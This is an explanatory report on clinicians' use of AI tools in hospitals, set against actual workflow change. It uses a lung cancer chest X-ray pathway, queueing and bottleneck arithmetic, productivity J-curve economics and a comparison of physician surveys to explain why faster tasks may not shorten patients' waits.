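# Clinicians' Use of AI Tools and Workflow Change in Hospitals: The Evidence

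## What separates using an AI tool from changing a workflow

Most artificial intelligence (AI) tools in hospitals help a clinician with one task, such as reading a scan or writing up a visit. Hospitals often hope for larger gains, such as shorter waits or treating more patients with the same staff. Whether a tool produces these gains depends partly on the workflow around it. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), loosely defines workflow as the tasks needed to reach a goal, in chronological order, and the people and resources they require.

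Tool use means a clinician works with an AI system while the steps of care, their order and the roles of staff stay the same. The workflow changes when a step moves to a different person, happens at a different point, or triggers a different next step. Clinicians in a hospital can use AI tools heavily without any change in workflow.

### From a chest X-ray to a diagnosis

A care pathway is the sequence of steps from a patient's first contact to diagnosis, treatment or discharge. For example, NHS England's *National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway* (2023) sets out the whole sequence for lung cancer, with a maximum time for most steps.

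Suppose a woman in Britain sees her general practitioner (GP) about a persistent cough. The GP requests a chest X-ray, and the patient waits for an appointment. At the hospital, a radiographer takes the image. The image then waits in a queue until a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) or a radiographer with extra training writes the report. NHS England wants that report before she leaves the department, or within 24 hours. If she has already gone home, someone has to call her back.

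A patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan, which gives a much more detailed picture, on the same day or within 72 hours. A radiologist or lung physician then looks at the CT alongside her symptoms and decides whether cancer is likely. If cancer is unlikely, she goes back to her GP or on to another clinic. If it is likely, she goes to a fast-track clinic, where she meets a specialist nurse and the team orders several tests at once: a PET-CT to look for spread, breathing tests, and perhaps a heart scan. She may also need a biopsy. The laboratory has three working days to identify the type of cancer and ten to report its molecular markers.

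NHS England's *Best practice timed diagnostic pathways* puts the first decision about the CT at day 3, the clinic at day 6, the meeting where specialists discuss the case at day 21, and the conversation in which the patient learns the result at day 28. On most of those days, nobody is working on the case and the patient is waiting for an appointment, a result or a meeting.

Real waits are often longer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives national medians for April 2025 of 2 days for the report on a GP's chest X-ray and 15 days for a chest CT, though the CT figure includes both urgent and routine scans. On these figures, the CT seems more likely than the X-ray report to be the bottleneck, the step whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole pathway.

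### Five things a study can measure

Researchers who ask whether AI "works" in such a pathway may be measuring any of five things.

| Level | Question | In the chest X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the clinician open the tool? | The hospital has switched on software that reads X-rays |
| Use | Does the clinician work with it, and how often? | The radiologist looks at the software's marks before writing the report |
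| Task time | How long does one step take? | The report comes out sooner |
| Workflow change | Do roles, order or triggers change? | An abnormal X-ray leads straight to a CT before the patient goes home |
| Results | Do patients or the hospital fare differently? | The patient learns her diagnosis sooner |

A hospital can have an AI tool that its clinicians rarely use. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) looks at AI tools built into the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which clinicians read and write patient data and order tests. It describes these tools as widely available but unevenly adopted, and suggests that hospitals have them partly because switching one on seems cheap. A count of hospitals with such a tool will therefore overstate how many doctors rely on it.

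The time a clinician spends on a task is different from the time it takes for the result to arrive. A radiologist may spend a few minutes on an X-ray whose report appears two days after the patient's visit. Software can shorten the radiologist's work or the wait for the report, but only shortening the work frees up any of the radiologist's time.

Workflow change is harder to observe than tool use because hospital databases seldom record it directly. *Using a Clinical Workflow Analysis to Enhance eHealth Implementation Planning* recommends working out who does what from direct observation, interviews, sensors, task diaries and EHR logs, then checking these sources against one another.

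A gain at one level may not lead to a gain at the next. Suppose the CT department scans urgent outpatients only on Thursdays. If AI moves our patient's X-ray up the queue, her report arrives on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, but she still has her CT on Thursday. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial by Woznitza and colleagues, found a similar pattern, with faster reports but no significant change in the time to CT or diagnosis. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, pointed out that the trial had left the usual care pathway unchanged.

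In other studies the pathway changed. The trial protocol *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of chest X-rays from general practice* involves no AI. A radiographer reports the image at once and the hospital offers a CT if the image looks suspicious, while the comparison group gets a report by the next working day. In Glasgow, the tool and the workflow changed together. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags abnormal X-rays alongside a new route to CT, in which staff expected administrators to phone patients and call them back. A faster diagnosis there could come from the software, the phone calls or both.

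In *Leveraging AI to reduce operational healthcare costs*, Wong, Nallamothu and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should redesign care around AI instead of fitting AI into existing practice. For example, individual doctors now decide how often to see a patient again, and their decisions vary widely and have little evidence behind them. If clinics booked follow-up appointments based on AI estimates of each patient's need, the schedule would change. This is a proposal, and its value would depend on how accurate the estimates were.

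Some cases are hard to classify. The eCQI Resource Center's *Workflow* entry, in a US government glossary, includes activities by computers as well as by staff, so by that definition any software that takes over a step changes the workflow. AI prioritisation moves scans that AI flags as abnormal to the front of the reading queue. This changes the order of patients within one queue, but each patient still goes through the same steps with the same people. Prioritisation therefore belongs with tool use unless the flag also triggers another step, such as a same-day CT.

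### The main kinds of tool

*Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, AHRQ, 2025) describes a hypothetical man whose smartwatch warns him of an irregular heartbeat. A chatbot tells him to contact a cardiologist. His doctor answers his message with an AI-generated reply, reads an AI summary of his history before the visit, and uses software to record the conversation. Another program finds scarring on his heart scan. AI is involved at every step, but care follows a familiar order: he messages the doctor, attends the visit, has a scan and hears the result.

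The recording software in that story is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Vendors also call this ambient documentation. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, these products can also write referral letters, attach clinical codes and suggest tasks such as scheduling. The guidance tells hospitals to make sure users review and approve the output before any further action, so the clinician's review remains part of the workflow. *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), from the US-based Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), counted about 60 scribes going into practice and reported that their notes eventually feed into medical billing.

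Imaging AI analyses X-rays, CTs and other scans. qXR, the program used in both the Glasgow study and LungIMPACT, assesses a chest X-ray within 30 seconds, checks for 29 types of abnormality and marks what it finds on the image. Angus and colleagues count more than 1,200 AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices, most of them for imaging.

Decision support tools advise or alert clinicians as they make a decision, such as whether to order a test. A typical tool scans the EHR for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompts the team to treat it. Angus and colleagues point out that such an alert may work on one ward and fail on another because its success depends heavily on how it fits with the other demands on staff.

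Some AI tools draft replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's website. The clinician usually edits the draft and sends it.

Chatbots differ from all of these because a clinician can start using one without the hospital's involvement. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) describes hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) consulting chatbots about possible diagnoses and treatments. In a survey the paper cites, two-thirds of hospitalists used some kind of AI in their clinical work, most often tools built on language models, as chatbots are. Many prefer versions built for medicine to general ones. Hospitals often haven't connected these programs to their own systems, so hospital records may not show that doctors use them, and researchers have to ask the doctors.

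Any of these tools can also change what a clinician's job consists of, even if the steps of the workflow stay the same. Biro and Salvador's AHRQ brief compares doctors who supervise automated decisions to pilots, who began to miss warnings and lose manual skills after autopilot was introduced. This kind of change would not show up in access figures or task times.

### What the common measures miss

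Time in notes is the number of minutes a clinician spends writing and editing documentation in the EHR. Researchers usually take it from audit logs, the system's time-stamped record of who opened and changed what. The logs leave out work done outside the EHR, such as correcting a scribe's draft in the scribe's own app. The measure also doesn't show how clinicians used any time they saved, such as whether they saw another patient or went home earlier.

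Report turnaround time runs from taking a scan to the finished radiology report. It leaves out the wait for the scan and everything after the report, including whether anyone acts on it. The starting point varies, though. An audit template from the Royal College of Radiologists collects the time the hospital received the GP's request, and an interval measured from then includes the wait for the X-ray.

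Measures of waiting time can also miss long delays. In England, the clock for the 28-day cancer standard starts when a doctor refers a patient for suspected cancer or a clinician upgrades her to the cancer pathway, which may happen only after an X-ray or CT. Her care can therefore meet the standard even if she waited three weeks for an X-ray before anyone suspected cancer. Most studies report the median wait, which the longest waits barely affect.

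A duplicated test repeats a patient's recent test when the earlier result is still valid. Researchers generally count repeats within a fixed window of days, so the count depends heavily on the window they choose. Some repeats within the window are medically appropriate, such as the blood tests that doctors repeat over several hours after a suspected heart attack. The count leaves out unnecessary first tests, as well as repeats of another hospital's scans if the researchers lack that hospital's records.

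The work relative value unit (wRVU) is the US measure of billed physician work. Each service is assigned a number of units for the doctor's time, skill and effort, and the doctor's output is the sum. If a routine visit counts for 1.3 units and a more complex one for 1.9, which is close to the US values for ordinary office visits, twenty routine visits total 26 units. If the doctor sees the same twenty patients but records five of the visits at the higher level, the total is 29, a rise of about 12% without any extra care. Coding intensity is how high on the billing scale a visit is recorded. A fuller note may justify a higher code for work the doctor had always done but never written down, or it may inflate the bill, and the wRVU total is the same in both cases.

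### How the study designs work

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups should differ in little else. It can randomise patients, doctors, hospitals or, as in LungIMPACT, working days. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, in random order. The Glasgow hospitals started in three groups, two months apart. A trial measures only the effect of the difference between its groups, so if doctors in both groups can see the AI's findings, it cannot show the effect of having AI at all. The result also applies to the software, screen design and training as a package, in the place where the trial ran. Angus and colleagues note that few AI tools have been tested in randomised trials, because such trials are slow and expensive.

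A difference-in-differences study compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Suppose doctors who adopt a scribe go from 70 minutes a day in notes to 58, while their colleagues go from 60 to 56. The adopters improved by 12 minutes, but 4 of those probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as a quieter season or an EHR update, so the estimated effect is 8 minutes. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes that without the scribe, the adopters' time would also have fallen by 4 minutes. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, though this does not guarantee that they would have continued to.

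A before-and-after study measures the same service before and after a tool is introduced, with no comparison group, so its result also reflects anything else that changed in the meantime. Woznitza and colleagues discuss a Scottish evaluation of X-ray AI in which the hospital also added a radiologist, administrative support and a pathway navigator, who guides patients through their appointments. That design can show whether the service as a whole got faster, but not how much of the change was due to the AI.

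Studying volunteers causes problems in all the designs, though in different ways. Doctors who sign up early for a scribe may like new software or may be overwhelmed by paperwork. If a doctor volunteers in her worst month, her figures will probably improve the next month with or without the scribe, and that recovery will inflate a difference-in-differences estimate of the scribe's effect. Randomising among volunteers removes this error because the volunteers who have to wait also recover. The estimate is still for doctors who wanted the tool, so a hospital that then gives it to every doctor may see a smaller effect.

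## Why a faster task may not shorten the wait

AI can save a clinician time on a task without shortening patients' waits. A different step in their care may be the bottleneck. The tool may also make the length of each task less predictable, which lengthens queues. Or the hospital may not yet have made the other changes it needs to benefit from the time saved.

### Moving the queue to the next step

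Suppose GPs refer 35 patients a day to a hospital, and each patient needs a scan, a report and then a clinic appointment. The hospital can scan 40 patients a day, report 30 scans and see 25 patients in clinic, so the clinic is the bottleneck. The hospital then buys AI that raises reporting capacity from 30 to 45 scans a day.

| Step | Daily capacity before AI | Queue grows each day by | Daily capacity with AI | Queue grows each day by |
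|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Report | 30 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Clinic | 25 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

Once the radiologists have cleared their backlog, nobody waits long for a report. But the clinic still sees only 25 patients a day, so its queue grows by the five extra patients whose reports are now finished each day. The wait for a report is much shorter, but the same number of patients finish the pathway. In practice the clinic's queue would eventually stop growing, because some patients would give up or go elsewhere, or the hospital would put on extra clinics.

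The example assumes that each step has its own staff and equipment. If the same radiologists read both X-rays and CTs, they could use the time saved on X-rays to report CTs. That would not make room for more CT appointments if the scanner was already fully booked.

By this argument, speeding up a step that is not the bottleneck should lengthen a later wait by about as much as it shortens the earlier one. If more patients finished the pathway without extra capacity at the later steps, that would count against the argument. A study therefore has to measure the later waits too. LungIMPACT did. Reports came faster but the time to CT did not change significantly, which fits the prediction. However, the trial did not vary CT capacity, so it cannot show that a shortage of CT slots was the reason.

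### How unpredictable task times lengthen a queue

Queues also form at steps that have capacity to spare, because patients arrive irregularly and some cases take longer than others. For one radiologist who takes cases one at a time, in order of arrival, the mean wait is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

W is the average time a case waits before the radiologist starts on it. λ (lambda) is the average number of cases that arrive per minute. S is the time one case takes, and E[S²] is the average of the squared case times. ρ (rho) is the share of the time the radiologist is busy, which equals λ multiplied by the average of S. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that ρ is below 1. If ρ reaches 1, work arrives at least as fast as the radiologist can do it, and the queue grows without limit.

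A 40-minute case adds 16 times as much to E[S²] as a 10-minute case because the time is squared. A long case adds more to the wait because a new patient is more likely to arrive during it and then has longer to wait until it ends. The term 1 − ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that is free. Halving it doubles the wait if the rest of the formula stays the same.

Suppose a case arrives every 12 minutes on average, and each takes the radiologist exactly 10 minutes. The radiologist is busy five-sixths of the time and E[S²] is 100, so the mean wait is (100/12) / (2 × 1/6), or 25 minutes. With AI, 90% of cases take 6 minutes, but the other 10% take 40 because the radiologist must find and correct a mistake the AI has made.

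| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean task time | 10 minutes | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 40 = 9.4 minutes |
| E[S²] | 100 | 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 1,600 = 192.4 |
| ρ | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Mean wait | 25 minutes | 37 minutes |

Most cases now go much faster and the radiologist has more spare time, but the average patient waits 12 minutes longer.

This result depends on the numbers assumed. Real cases don't all take exactly 10 minutes. If their times had varied around that mean with a standard deviation of about 7 minutes, the wait without AI would already have been 37 minutes, and the tool would have made no difference to it. If each mistake had led to a 20-minute case instead of a 40-minute one, the wait with AI would have been about 8 minutes. A hospital can't tell which of these situations it is in from the mean task time alone.

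AI prioritisation changes the order of a queue without making each scan faster to read. If ten scans are waiting and each takes 10 minutes to read, moving the last one to the front shortens that patient's wait by 90 minutes and makes the other nine patients wait 10 minutes longer each. The mean wait does not change. Reordering may still be worthwhile if the patient moved forward is much sicker, so studies should report the waits of flagged and unflagged patients separately.

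### What *Queue & AI* proves

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the same formula to office work in general and lists medical triage among the kinds of work it could describe. In its model, AI produces a draft that takes almost no human time, and a person reviews it. The reviewer misses some errors, which cause more work later. The human time for a task is therefore the review time plus, occasionally, the time for a long repair.

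They use the term "variance wedge" for cases where AI lowers the mean time per task but raises the mean wait. They prove that AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + cₐ²) / (1 + cₕ²) < (τₕ / τₐ)² × (1 − λτₐ) / (1 − λτₕ)

Here τₐ and τₕ are the mean human times per task with AI and by hand, and c² measures how much those times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The left side is how much less predictable task times become with AI. The right side is how much less predictable they can become before AI no longer shortens the wait. This limit is higher when AI saves more time and when the team was busier to begin with.

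In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour on average by hand. With AI, the review takes half an hour, 15% of tasks come back for repair, and the mean falls to 51 minutes. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, so an overstretched department stands to gain more from such a tool than a quiet one. This is hard to reconcile with their warning, in the closing discussion, that task speed and waiting diverge most in systems near capacity.

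The paper's model also gives some support to that warning. A reviewer with a long queue has a reason to check less, because each minute spent on one draft delays everyone else. In the model, the best policy is to pass a draft unread if its estimated risk of error is below θ / (κK), where θ is the penalty for the delay that reviewing causes, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the penalty for an error that escapes. As the queue grows, θ rises and reviewers pass more drafts unread. In one illustration, the cut-off rises from an 11% risk of error to 33% when risky drafts become more common. A busy department might therefore let more errors through, which would reduce the gain.

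The paper also covers teams that can't keep up by hand. AI can stop their queue from growing only if review and expected repairs take less time than doing the work by hand, and only if enough cases go through AI. In the radiology example above, 6.2 cases an hour would take 62 minutes by hand, so at least 54% of cases would have to go through AI for the radiologist to keep up.

These are proofs about a model, with numbers chosen for illustration and no workplace data. The model treats a whole team as a single worker and all tasks as alike, and it assumes that the team repairs its own errors. If a false alarm on an X-ray takes up a GP's afternoon instead, radiology's queue doesn't grow, and the tool looks better than it is. The formula also adds the repair to the original task, as if the reviewer did both in one sitting. If the extra 34 minutes in the radiology example came back as a separate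 job at a random later time, the mean wait would be about 29 minutes, which is still longer than 25 minutes but without most of the increase.

A department can test the inequality by logging how long each case occupies its staff, including repairs, and working out whether waits should rise or fall. If waits repeatedly moved the other way and the department roughly met the model's assumptions, the model would be wrong for that department. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the variability in these times with AI is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on rare, long cases. A trial of a few weeks that records only mean task times could not test the theory.

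### Gains that depend on other investments

Queueing theory takes the workflow as given. Economists who study new technology have asked why organisations take so long to change their workflows. They call a technology "general-purpose" if many industries can use it, it keeps improving and it leads to further inventions. Steam power and computers are examples.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a technology like AI pays off only after firms have also invested in new processes, training and management experience. Productivity statistics largely miss these investments. Suppose a clinic's staff work 1,000 hours a month and see 1,000 patients. For a while, they spend 100 of those hours redesigning appointments around a new tool and see only 900 patients. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the new process isn't counted as output. Later, the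 staff see 1,100 patients in the same 1,000 hours. Measured productivity has then risen 22% from its low point, though the clinic is only 10% more productive than when it started. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting the hidden investments related to computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The estimate covers computing across the whole economy. The method infers these investments from stock-market values, so it would be hard to apply to the many hospitals that have no shares.

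Evidence on AI itself comes from factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used US Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 and records on tens of thousands of manufacturers. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation on an index of AI use. A method designed to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting. Early adopters that survived then grew faster. The initial losses seem to have been more than a measurement problem, because stocks of half-finished goods rose and older plants dropped management practices that had worked well. Dropping those practices explains roughly half of the older plants' loss. The researchers did not know the exact year in which each plant adopted AI, so they could not say when the gains overtook the losses.

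Electrification is the classic case of a long delay between a new technology and its productivity gains. Steam-powered factories ran a whole production line from one engine, as the History News Network describes, so their owners stacked the floors around it and connected the machines by belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor gained almost nothing, according to Buteau in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*. The gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building. London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. US manufacturing productivity growth sped up only after the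 First World War, as David and Wright show in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

A hospital can start using a scribe without rebuilding its premises, so the delay may be much shorter, but it still has to give staff time to learn. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers, cites interviews suggesting that managers undermine the gains from AI when they raise targets without allowing time for training.

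Supporters of the J-curve can use it to excuse almost any failure. If a hospital sees no benefit after two years, they can say that it is still in the dip. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that the technology's promise is unfounded, and in the early years both views predict the same flat figures. If the investment theory is right, hospitals that retrain staff and reorganise should later pull ahead of hospitals that buy the same tool and do neither. If there is no gap after several years, the theory is probably wrong about that tool.

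### The precedent of electronic records

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Health care met a similar paradox with the EHR, which the US government spent $27 billion to promote under a 2009 law. RAND's *Productivity Gains from Health IT Must Await Bigger Changes to Health System* (2012) suggested that the results were disappointing because clinics and hospitals had digitised their paper routines without changing them, and because the usual measures missed the gains. For example, a doctor who settles a problem by phone instead of in a visit looks less productive by those measures, even if the patient gets equally good care with less trouble.

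These explanations lead to different remedies, and evidence on hospital costs helps show which explanation is right. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a 2014 study by Dranove and colleagues in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Costs fell at larger hospitals and in cities with many health IT workers, but only several years after the hospitals adopted electronic records. Hospitals without such a workforce nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and had seen little benefit. Big-city hospitals differ from others in many ways, so the local workforce may not be the whole explanation. Still, the pattern is what the investment theory predicts, and it suggests that waiting alone is not enough.

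MIT News' *IT in health care has produced modest changes — so far* reports on a review by an MIT health economist that found small improvements in both productivity and patient outcomes, so the longer record is better than the word "paradox" implies.

### Adding a tool or redesigning the system

Gaskell's *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change* explains Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's distinction between a "point solution", which improves one procedure without changing anything around it, and a "system solution", which also changes the procedures that depend on it. The distinction fits hospitals well. In this report's terms, a point solution is tool use and a system solution involves workflow change.

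Agrawal and colleagues give the example of emergency department doctors deciding which patients to test for a heart attack. The definitive test, cardiac catheterisation, is invasive and costs about $28,000. A stress test costs about $4,000 but is less accurate, and a patient who tests positive still needs catheterisation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used data on 246,265 visits to one hospital to build an AI that predicted heart attacks better than the doctors did. With the same number of tests, it could have found more of the patients who needed treatment.

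Better predictions make the stress test less useful because they identify more patients as clearly at high or low risk. But doctors and managers may disagree about dropping it. In Agrawal and colleagues' illustrative figures, both groups would send a patient with a 15% risk for a stress test and one with a 99% risk straight to catheterisation. At 50%, the doctors would still start with a stress test, while the managers would rather skip it. To get the full benefit, the hospital might have to change its billing or its liability rules, or stop offering the stress test. It might instead decide that the AI's benefits don't justify the dispute.

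*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021) models another source of friction. When AI tailors decisions to each case, the decisions vary more, which causes problems for anyone whose work depends on them. If every patient with chest pain gets a stress test, for instance, the testing lab knows roughly how many to expect. If clinicians using AI send some of these patients home and others to catheterisation, both the lab and the catheterisation team need a new way to plan their day. Keeping departments independent makes a tool easier to adopt, but the hospital then gives up the gains from coordinating them.

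The clearest test would compare four groups: usual care, the tool alone, the redesign alone, and both together. If the tool alone did as well as both together, there would be no case for the redesign. The redesign alone might also do as well as both, and then the hospital would not need the AI. This is a real possibility for chest X-rays, because radiographers can report them immediately without it.

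### When the tool is enough

None of these arguments rules out a large gain from a tool alone. Suppose the hospital in the first example could report only 20 scans a day instead of 30. Reporting would then be the bottleneck. If AI raised reporting capacity to 45 scans a day, 25 patients a day could finish the pathway instead of 20, with no other change. Reporting capacity would more than double, but the gain would be 25% because the clinic would become the new bottleneck.

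Near full capacity, even a slightly faster task can cut waits sharply. If 5.8 cases an hour reach the radiologist and each takes exactly 10 minutes, the mean wait is 145 minutes. Cutting every case to 9.4 minutes would reduce the wait to 47 minutes. With the erratic tool from the earlier example, which also averages 9.4 minutes a case but occasionally takes 40, the wait would still fall to about 102 minutes.

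In an outpatient clinic, the bottleneck may well be the doctor's time. A scribe that saves her half an hour a day could let her see another patient, if she wants to and patients are waiting. Any output gains from scribes would therefore be consistent with the bottleneck argument.

The delay may also be shorter this time. Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023), in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, accept that new technology is harder to introduce in health care than in other industries. But they argue that generative AI improves quickly, and that health care organisations are more ready to change their workflows than they were when electronic records arrived. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the J-curve papers, so he takes the usual delay seriously. Their forecast still assumes that hospitals will make the complementary changes.

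If the assisted task is the bottleneck, output should rise soon after the tool arrives, up to the capacity of the next step. This is a fair test only if researchers identify the bottleneck beforehand. Otherwise they can explain any result by deciding afterwards whether the task was the bottleneck.

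## Surveys of clinicians' and hospitals' use of AI

In recent surveys, the share of doctors who use AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Some of that gap is probably real, because British GPs seem to use AI less than American doctors do. But the surveys also define use differently, and different definitions can produce figures just as far apart within a single sample.

### American doctors

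The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices. Its full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the same 81% "any awareness or use".

In 2026, the AMA asked doctors which of 17 uses of AI were currently part of their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The 72% excludes another 9% whom the AMA counted as users but who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The comparisons with earlier years are rough because the 2026 survey listed more uses and the AMA began to include partly completed questionnaires.

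The average number of AI uses per doctor rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, mostly because more doctors started using AI. The average must include doctors who don't use AI, since the seven most common uses alone come to about 2.5 per user. Among users only, the average rose from roughly 2.9 to 3.2, if the AMA calculated both years' averages in the same way.

| What doctors use AI for (AMA) | 2024 | 2026 |
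|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at a teaching hospital in Atlanta and is the source of the two-thirds figure that Maw and colleagues cite. In August 2025, Bagla and colleagues emailed all 70 of the hospital's hospitalists, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67%) used AI in their clinical work, though some may use it seldom. The share among all 70 would be 51% if none of the 16 who didn't reply used AI, and 74%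 if all of them did. Bagla and colleagues think 67% is probably too high, because people who don't use AI have less reason to answer a survey about it.

Of the 36 users, 28 relied mainly on OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions from journals and guidelines and is free to verified US clinicians. Only four mainly used ChatGPT. The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any of these tools. Nearly all the users asked AI miscellaneous questions, such as which drugs have a rare side effect, and 31 used it to list possible diagnoses. But when asked how often they used it for diagnoses, 25 answered "never" or "rarely" (up to a quarter of the time), and only three answered "often" or "always". The question didn't specify a quarter of what, so a doctor who consults AI about every puzzling case but has few such cases could also answer "rarely".

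Hardly any of the Atlanta hospitalists reported using AI to write notes, one of the most common uses in the AMA survey. One reason may be that Bagla and colleagues didn't list notes as an option, so respondents had to write them in. Another possible reason is that doctors have to copy text back and forth if their AI tool isn't connected to the EHR. Of the 18 hospitalists who didn't use AI, 14 preferred other resources, such as the research database PubMed, and 7 doubted its accuracy.

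### Doctors in Britain and Ireland

The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 2,108 GPs across the UK, run with their professional college. Of the respondents, 28% said they currently use AI tools in clinical practice: 13% used only tools their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. More than half of the users had therefore found at least one tool themselves. Among users, 57% used AI for notes and other clinical documentation and 28% for clinical decisions.

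A separate survey of UK GPs covered only generative AI, which produces new text or images. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 25% of GPs used it in clinical practice, up from 20% a year earlier.

Young doctors are not always the most likely to use AI. In the Nuffield Trust survey, GPs under 35 were the most likely to bring their own tools, but those aged 45 to 54 were more likely than the youngest to use tools from their practice. In a survey of 516 doctors in Ireland that RTÉ reported, those aged 50 to 64 were the most likely to use AI.

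### How the definition changes the figure

In June 2025, 571 doctors told the Royal College of Physicians, whose members are mostly hospital specialists, how often they used AI in clinical practice. According to the college's *Snapshot of UK physicians*, 16% used it every day, 15% weekly, 6% monthly and 33% rarely, while 30% never did. In total, 70% used AI at least occasionally and 31% used it at least weekly. The college stressed that most were not regular users.

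The highest figures for frequent use come from Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells AI decision support to hospitals. For the company's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos asked 203 US doctors and 152 nurses how often they use generative AI at work. Among the doctors, 74% used it at least once a week, 38% used it several times a day, and 9% never used it. A year earlier, 38% of doctors used it weekly and 43% had never used it.

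That weekly figure is slightly higher than the AMA's 72% for any use, although weekly use should be no more common than any use. The wording may explain part of the difference. A doctor who uses a chatbot to prepare a talk uses AI "at work", but might not pick any of the uses on the AMA's list. Ipsos also recruited its doctors from online panels, whose members may be more willing than most doctors to try new software. And with only 203 doctors, chance alone could move the figure by about six percentage points in either direction.

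For *AI in practice* (2026), Philips, which makes scanners and patient monitors, surveyed 2,011 doctors, nurses and physician assistants in ten countries in early 2026. Of these, 65% said their use of AI tools provided by their organisation had increased in the past year. This figure measures change, so it would leave out a radiologist who has used the same program every day for three years but include a nurse who went from using one twice a year to four times a year. In the same survey, 40% were using AI to transcribe notes and 48% were using generative AI as a "buddy" for discussing ideas about work.

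| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | US doctors, early 2026 | At least one of 17 uses in their practice | 72% |
| Wolters Kluwer | US doctors, March 2026 | Generative AI at work, at least weekly | 74% |
| Wolters Kluwer | The same doctors | Generative AI at work, several times a day | 38% |
| Bagla and colleagues | Hospitalists in Atlanta, August 2025 | Any use in clinical work | 67% |
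| Royal College of Physicians | UK physicians, June 2025 | Any use in clinical practice, even rarely | 70% |
| Royal College of Physicians | The same physicians | Use at least weekly | 31% |
| Nuffield Trust | UK GPs, 2025 | Current use in clinical practice | 28% |

### What hospitals run and test

Hospitals were using predictive models before they used chatbots. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues studied a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that about two-thirds used such models. According to Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), 61% of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Nong and colleagues asked about local tests, which use the hospital's own data, because a model that works well where it was developed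 may do worse on other patients. Wong and colleagues give the 61% as a share of all US hospitals, but it is a share of only those that used models. About 40% of all hospitals had tested their models for accuracy.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief, reports the next round of the same survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their EHR, up from 66% the year before. The share was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 37% among independent ones. It was 90% among customers of the leading EHR vendor and 50% among other hospitals. Hospitals may therefore have these models largely because of the record system they bought.

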